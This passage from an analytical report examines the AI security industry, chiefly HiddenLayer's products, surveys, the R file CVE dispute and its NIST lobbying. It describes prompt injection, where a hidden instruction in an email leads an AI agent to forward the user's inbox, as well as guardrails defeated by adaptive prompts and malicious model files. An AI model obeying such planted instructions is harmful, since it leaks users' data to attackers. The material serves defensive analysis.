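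CrowdStrike (2025) said the purchase would give it the industry's "first complete AI Detection and Response (AIDR)", and that this would transform AI security as EDR had transformed endpoint security. HiddenLayer had already been selling a product called AIDR for at least six months, so the claim to be first depends heavily on the word "complete". Sestito had already made the same comparison to EDR, which CrowdStrike says it pioneered.

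These purchases support his claim that AI needs a layer of protection that ordinary security tools lack. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks know what their existing products can detect, and both still paid hundreds of millions of dollars to add to them. Forrester's explanation is that older tools don't recognize prompt injection or tampering with models. The buying continued into the following spring, when Curry (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Targets AI Agents and Browser Security*, likewise described a new layer of the security stack.

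However, the acquisition prices don't show how many attacks a detector catches, and they may partly reflect other motives. According to Forrester, the buyers also wanted to hire scarce experts and, above all, "to avoid being the only major player without an AI security story".

The purchases give much less support to the idea that the layer should come from an independent company. Forrester told security chiefs that model scanning, prompt filtering and controls on agents were coming to the platforms they already used, and that they would not need to combine separate products. It warned that integration would take time. Once that work is done, security chiefs could buy the tool just like any other, as Sestito predicted, because it would come in the same contract as the others.

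HiddenLayer's argument for independence doesn't rule this out. The company wants security tools to be independent of whoever supplies the model, and CrowdStrike would meet that condition about as well as HiddenLayer does. A model supplier that buys security companies is harder to reconcile with the argument, and Curry names OpenAI among the recent acquirers. A customer who got both the model and its protection from OpenAI would have a security layer that wasn't independent of the model's supplier.

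There is some historical support for each side. Graham argued in 2023 that startups have consistently been the ones to secure each new kind of computing infrastructure, and they did build most of what the large companies then bought. But the startups themselves are often acquired. By Meftah's count, the roughly 170 past finalists of the Innovation Sandbox had been involved in 75 acquisitions by 2023. Pangea's founder, Oliver Friedrichs, had won the contest with an earlier company, Phantom Cyber, and sold it to Splunk two years later. Forrester's analysts thought most of the 2025 finalists looked like "glorified features" and expected larger companies to absorb the majority within two years. F5 bought CalypsoAI, one of the ten finalists, within months.

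Investors are still funding independent companies. AIR Security, which makes a firewall for AI agents, came out of stealth in September 2026 with $50 million (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). The next month, Harmonic Security, whose software oversees how employees use AI, raised $50 million and had more than 100 corporate customers (Lagonsin, 2026, *Harmonic Security raises USD $50 million in Series B*). Geordie AI, also an AI security company, won the 2026 Innovation Sandbox (Forrester, 2026, *RSAC Innovation Sandbox 2026*). However, investors can also profit when a company like CrowdStrike buys a startup, so this funding doesn't necessarily mean they expect these companies to stay independent.

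Better evidence would come from customers who already have a large security suite, try its AI features, and pay HiddenLayer anyway. Some of the 50 new customers may have done that, but the company hasn't said so. CFi.CN reports that over 90% of the past year's growth came from customers who joined during that year. If they signed annual contracts, most of them have yet to decide whether to renew, and will do so just as the suite vendors finish integrating their acquisitions.

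## What do critics say about security vendors defining the problem?

Critics of the AI security industry doubt whether its products stop attacks and whether attacks are common enough to matter to customers. Much of the evidence on how common attacks are comes from companies that sell protection. Few of the critics name HiddenLayer, and some have commercial interests of their own.

### Do the products stop a determined attacker?

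Sander Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a competition that collected over 600,000 attacks on language models. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he describes a typical sale, though he admits his account is somewhat speculative. The vendor runs automated red-teaming software, which attacks the customer's model to find weaknesses, then shows the alarming results to the security chief and offers a guardrail as the remedy. Schulhoff argues that the test proves little, because every current language model can be tricked and the software will always find something. He also argues that the guardrail fails, because attackers can trick it too.

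His text doesn't mention HiddenLayer, but the company sells both products. According to HiddenLayer, its platform in 2025 included "one-click vulnerability testing" alongside AIDR.

Schulhoff's best argument is that vendors usually measure a guardrail's detection rate with a fixed list of prompts that were written to fool other models. A real attacker would keep changing the prompt until it worked. Researchers who let attackers adapt in this way, including Schulhoff and co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, found the guardrails and other defences they tested easy to break.

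Two of his other arguments are weaker. He calculates that the number of possible prompts is a one followed by a million zeros, and concludes that even a guardrail that catches 99% of attacks can't be checked properly. But nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, and you can't tell much from their number about how hard it is to find one that works. He also reports that guardrails didn't discourage people in his live contests, but the contestants had come to break guardrails, while a thief can look for an easier target.

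Schulhoff advises limiting what an AI system can reach and do. A chatbot with no access to tools or databases can't do much damage. An agent that runs code should do so in an isolated environment (a sandbox) with no access to outside data. He reserves his concern for systems such as an email assistant that reads messages from strangers and can also send mail. A hidden instruction in one message could make it forward the user's inbox to an attacker. Schulhoff has a commercial interest too. He sells courses, red-teaming and security advice, and his first advice to companies is to get an expert.

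HiddenLayer concedes much of this. Its *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) acknowledges that attackers routinely bypass guardrails or attack them directly, and tells customers to "move beyond guardrails" to monitoring, testing and incident response. Schulhoff calls observability (keeping track of what a system does) very important and useful. His criticism therefore applies most directly to HiddenLayer's prompt classifier, and less to its records of what an agent did.

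A leaky filter can also be worth having if somebody acts on what it catches. Suppose a guardrail blocks 95% of attack messages:

- An attacker who sends 20 messages has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰).
- If the operator suspends the account after three blocked messages, the chance falls to 14% (1 − 0.95³).

A reader made a similar point under Schulhoff's post, noting that people become suspicious after a few attempts to con them. The 14% is optimistic, because a skilled attacker learns from each failure, can open new accounts and may practice elsewhere. Suspensions would also lock out honest users who set off false alarms, and they don't help against the poisoned email, because its sender has no account to suspend.

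When an email hides an instruction to an AI agent, Tim Van hamme argues, it is better to watch what the agent does as well as what it reads. He wrote *Inside the AI security conclave* after an invitation-only seminar of computer scientists at Dagstuhl in Germany. He reports a consensus there that language models will always be vulnerable to determined attackers, and concludes that defenders should study the whole application, including which tools it calls and what data it opens. A filter might miss the hidden instruction, but a monitor could still notice the agent forwarding mail to an address it had never used before.

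Van hamme is co-founder and chief technology officer of Blue41, whose web address belongs to the computer science department of KU Leuven in Belgium. Blue41 sells this kind of monitoring, and the post ends with an invitation to book an introduction. He writes that flagging unusual actions "effectively enforces least privilege", the principle that a program should have only the access it needs. That overstates what monitoring does, because an assistant without permission to send mail can't leak anything by email, whereas a monitor has to detect the leak in time. If the assistant writes to new addresses all day, one more may not look unusual.

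Sestito agrees with Schulhoff about the problem but is reluctant to accept his remedy. In March 2026 he said that the more authority an agent has, the more damage it can do if compromised, but that security must evolve "without limiting the very autonomy that makes these systems valuable" (HiddenLayer published the remark with its annual survey). Removing permissions an agent doesn't need takes little work and doesn't depend on detecting anything, so it makes sense to do that first. Monitoring is most useful for the permissions the agent does need, such as an email assistant's ability to read and send email.

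### The R dispute of 2024

Other critics accuse vendors of inflating threats. HiddenLayer faced this charge in 2024 after two of its researchers, Kasimir Schulz and Kieran Evans, reported that a data file for R, a programming language for statistics, could run hidden code. R can store a "promise", an expression that it doesn't evaluate until something needs the value. An attacker could save a promise containing malicious code in a file. Anyone who loaded the file and then looked at the contents would run the code before they could inspect it.

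According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2024-27322* (2024), HiddenLayer itself assigned the finding its CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software vulnerability, and scored its severity at 8.8 out of 10. The programme authorises some companies to do this, but here the company with the most to gain from the finding also decided that it counted as a vulnerability. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added its own assessment to the record, rating the technical impact as total but listing only a proof of concept, with no known attacks.

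In *CVE-2024-27322 Should Never Have Been Assigned*, Bob Rudis called the reported R vulnerability known and expected behaviour, and accused "a security vendor" he didn't name of seeking hype before that year's RSA Conference. In *Everything you never wanted to know about the R vulnerability*, Ivan Krylov called it "cheap PR" by a company whose name "starts with Hidden and ends with Layer". Neither was promoting a paid product. Rudis offered a free tool for checking R files, and Krylov, who writes as an academic, was working on a safer way to read them.

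The critics had good technical grounds. Rudis pointed out that a data file can contain a function that R runs automatically when the user quits, and posted a harmless example that opens the calculator. Krylov showed two other ways to save a promise in a file that still worked after R's developers changed the software. He added that an attacker doesn't need promises, because a saved statistical model usually contains executable code that the attacker could replace.

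The critics thought R files were more dangerous than HiddenLayer's report suggested. They complained that the danger was old, that "vulnerability" was the wrong word for it, and that users might now upgrade and wrongly feel safe.

R's developers partly agreed with HiddenLayer. Their reply, printed in the CERT Coordination Center's *R Programming Language implementations are vulnerable to arbitrary code execution* (2024), begins "The report is correct". It notes that R, like Python and other general-purpose systems, has always been able to start other programs, and that the reported trick used this ability in a way "very much hidden from the user". The R Core Team's *Statement on CVE-2024-27322* called the problem a bug, said that version 4.4.0 had fixed it, and rejected the idea of "wider security implications". The developers have their language's reputation to protect, but they also told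 users to open data only from trusted sources, the same advice Rudis and Krylov gave.

The wait for a fix could be an innocent explanation for the timing. HiddenLayer reserved the CVE number on 23 February, CERT/CC notified the R project on 8 April, the developers scheduled the corrected version for 24 April, and the finding became public on 29 April. Waiting for a fix is normal practice, and more considerate than Skylight had been towards Cylance. HiddenLayer may still have welcomed the publicity just before the conference.

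Known behaviour can also do harm. MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes ShadowRay, a case involving Ray, a software framework used for AI. One of Ray's interfaces didn't check whether users were authorised. Security scans left this out because of a dispute over whether it was a feature or a vulnerability, and unknown attackers exploited it. A CVE number can be useful even when experts already know about a problem, since many companies only look for problems that have one.

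Either way, the dispute is about malicious files, which are a matter for HiddenLayer's scanner and not for MLDR.

Harkins's February 2024 letter to NIST is a clearer case of inflation. Under a heading about a "clear and present danger", HiddenLayer described more than a hundred pages on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, where people were running bots for an Iranian messaging app. HiddenLayer admitted that it didn't know what the bots were for. They might have been sending spam, but nobody had attacked a model.

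### What HiddenLayer's surveys measure

Sestito argues that attacks on models are common but that companies either don't notice them or keep quiet about them. HiddenLayer's main statistical evidence is the annual surveys it has commissioned or published since 2023.

| Year | Respondents | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 151 | 86% concerned about the security of their models |
| 2024 | 150 | 77% identified a breach of their AI in the past year |
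| 2025 | 250 | 74% definitely knew of a breach in 2024 |
| 2026 | 250 | 31% didn't know whether they had had a breach |

According to SDM's *Study*, respondents to the 2023 Forrester survey were responsible for AI security and ranked director or above. Depending on the threat, 40% to 52% of them were either handling it manually or still discussing what to do. Harkins told NIST that this meant "most if not all AI in use today" had insufficient protection or none.

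That doesn't follow, because even at the top of the range, 48% of respondents gave some other answer. The figure also counts a manual process together with having no plan, although a manual process is a form of protection and may be adequate for a company with three models. The survey counted people at companies, so it can't show what share of AI systems had protection. Concern is no better as a measure, since a careful company may be both worried and well defended.

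The company's own summary also overstated the result. HiddenLayer (2023) wrote that the majority of firms "still use manual processes", but the share was at most 52% for any threat, and that included firms still at the discussion stage.

The wording of the survey questions favoured a product. HiddenLayer's *Forrester Opportunity Snapshot* reproduces three of them, including how interested respondents are in investing in "a technology solution" and what the benefits of having one are. As printed, neither of these two questions covers whether respondents would prefer to train staff, restrict access or build tougher models.

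One survey result from 2023 does not fit well with Sestito's argument about data scientists. More than three-quarters of respondents said IT operations was responsible for the security of their models, and 61% named security professionals, but only 40% named data scientists. Nearly all chose more than one role, so data scientists were apparently not often left to secure models alone.

The later surveys cover breaches, which is more relevant, but HiddenLayer's announcements don't define "breach". HiddenLayer (2024) reported that 77% of companies had identified one. That figure came from 150 people, but press coverage such as BetaNews' *77 percent of companies have seen breaches in their AI* (2024) presented it as a fact about companies in general. Commenting on the results, Sestito called AI "the most vulnerable technology ever to be deployed in production systems", but the survey covered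 only AI, so it can't support a comparison with every other technology.

The following year, HiddenLayer announced that breaches had risen from 67% to 74%. Its headline figure a year earlier had been 77%, which would make 74% a fall. The 67% may be the share of respondents who were certain of a breach, with the 77% including those who only suspected one, but HiddenLayer didn't explain the difference in its announcement.

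Harkins used looser language when he discussed the 2025 results with ReversingLabs. He gave the figure as 76% and described it as an "AI related security or breach incident at some level". A third of respondents reported incidents involving chatbots, and he said these included attempts at manipulation. Almost any company with a public chatbot could report an attempt, but most people would take "breach" to mean a successful one.

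The 2025 figures also cast doubt on the claim that attacks go unseen. Pearcy (2025), in *Top 5 AI Threat Vectors in 2025*, a post on HiddenLayer's website, reports that 74% of respondents had definitely experienced a breach but only 32% used a technology solution to monitor or defend their AI. At least 42% therefore knew of a breach without such a tool. Either other methods detect many of these incidents, or respondents who answered "definitely" were less certain than the word suggests. The most common source of breaches, at 45%, was malware in models from public sites, which again calls for a scanner more than a monitor.

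In 2026 HiddenLayer emphasised uncertainty instead. Its announcement described the 31% who didn't know whether they had had a breach as "over a third", and the page for the full report cites "500+ security professionals", twice the number in the announcement. In its September funding announcement, HiddenLayer corrected the fraction to "nearly a third" and used it to argue for continuous monitoring. The figure is a fair reason to keep better records, but a company that doesn't know whether it had a breach may not have had one, so the 31% can't count as hidden attacks.

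### Are attacks common but undisclosed?

The surveys better support Sestito's point that organisations keep quiet about AI breaches. In 2025, 45% of organisations said they had chosen not to report an AI-related breach because they feared for their reputation, and in 2026, 53% admitted to withholding a report. People have little reason to invent such an embarrassing answer. Harkins acknowledged to ReversingLabs that the data are self-reported and that some incidents may not have needed public disclosure, but he still found the share startling. It would be surprising if every one of those incidents was trivial.

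Schulhoff explains the lack of known serious attacks differently. He writes that prompt injection hasn't yet caused serious damage, partly because few companies had deployed agents and partly because the agents weren't very good. *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*, a summary of his interview in Lenny's Newsletter, makes the same point and predicts major incidents soon. Agents have become much more capable since then. If he is right, serious cases should increasingly come to light, because stolen money and leaked customer data are hard to hide for long. Sestito's explanation is more plausible for model theft, since someone who copies a model through repeated queries over time could go undetected indefinitely.

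There is little independent data to help settle this. MITRE's catalogue doesn't estimate how common attacks are, and HiddenLayer contributes to it, so it isn't fully independent of the industry. ShadowRay was a real attack, but it exploited a missing authorisation check, and a monitor that analyses queries to a model would probably have missed it.

Harkins's letter to NIST cites the AI Incident Database, which has over 2,000 reports. They cover harm caused by AI systems, whether or not anyone attacked them, so the total provides almost no evidence about the need for attack detection. IBM and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell security, surveyed 1,000 executives, and their report similarly doesn't clearly separate attacks on AI from attacks that use it. It cites hackers who used Anthropic's Claude to attack 30 organisations. That was mainly an attack carried out with a model, and the victims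 would have needed ordinary security whether or not they had any AI of their own.

In HiddenLayer's defence, sellers are often the first to see a new kind of attack, and few others have a reason to pay for research on it. The company's financial interest doesn't make its figures false. But it has better evidence than surveys. It could publish, without naming customers, how many confirmed attacks its monitors detect in a year, how many succeeded, and how many alerts were false. Mandatory disclosure would also help, and 85% of respondents in 2026 said they supported it.

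### The request to NIST

Harkins also used his letter to ask NIST to include in its standards, which many American organisations follow, tools that are "purpose built specifically to provide runtime protection for AI models". He wanted the agency to coordinate this with FedRAMP and CMMC, the US government's security programmes for cloud services and defence contractors. A company that needs government contracts might then have had to buy something like MLDR whether or not it thought it had a problem.

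The letter's details would also have suited HiddenLayer. It calls for tools that can handle many types of model and work in any cloud or on a customer's own machines. An independent vendor's product can meet that description more easily than the protection a model supplier builds for its own service.

Much of the letter is sensible advice that favours no particular seller. Harkins recommended that organisations keep a list of the AI they use, work out what would happen if someone compromised it, and plan how to respond to incidents. Runtime monitoring may be sensible too. But NIST could have asked companies to show that they can detect and contain an attack, and let them choose whether to do that with a dedicated product, tighter permissions or a change to the model.
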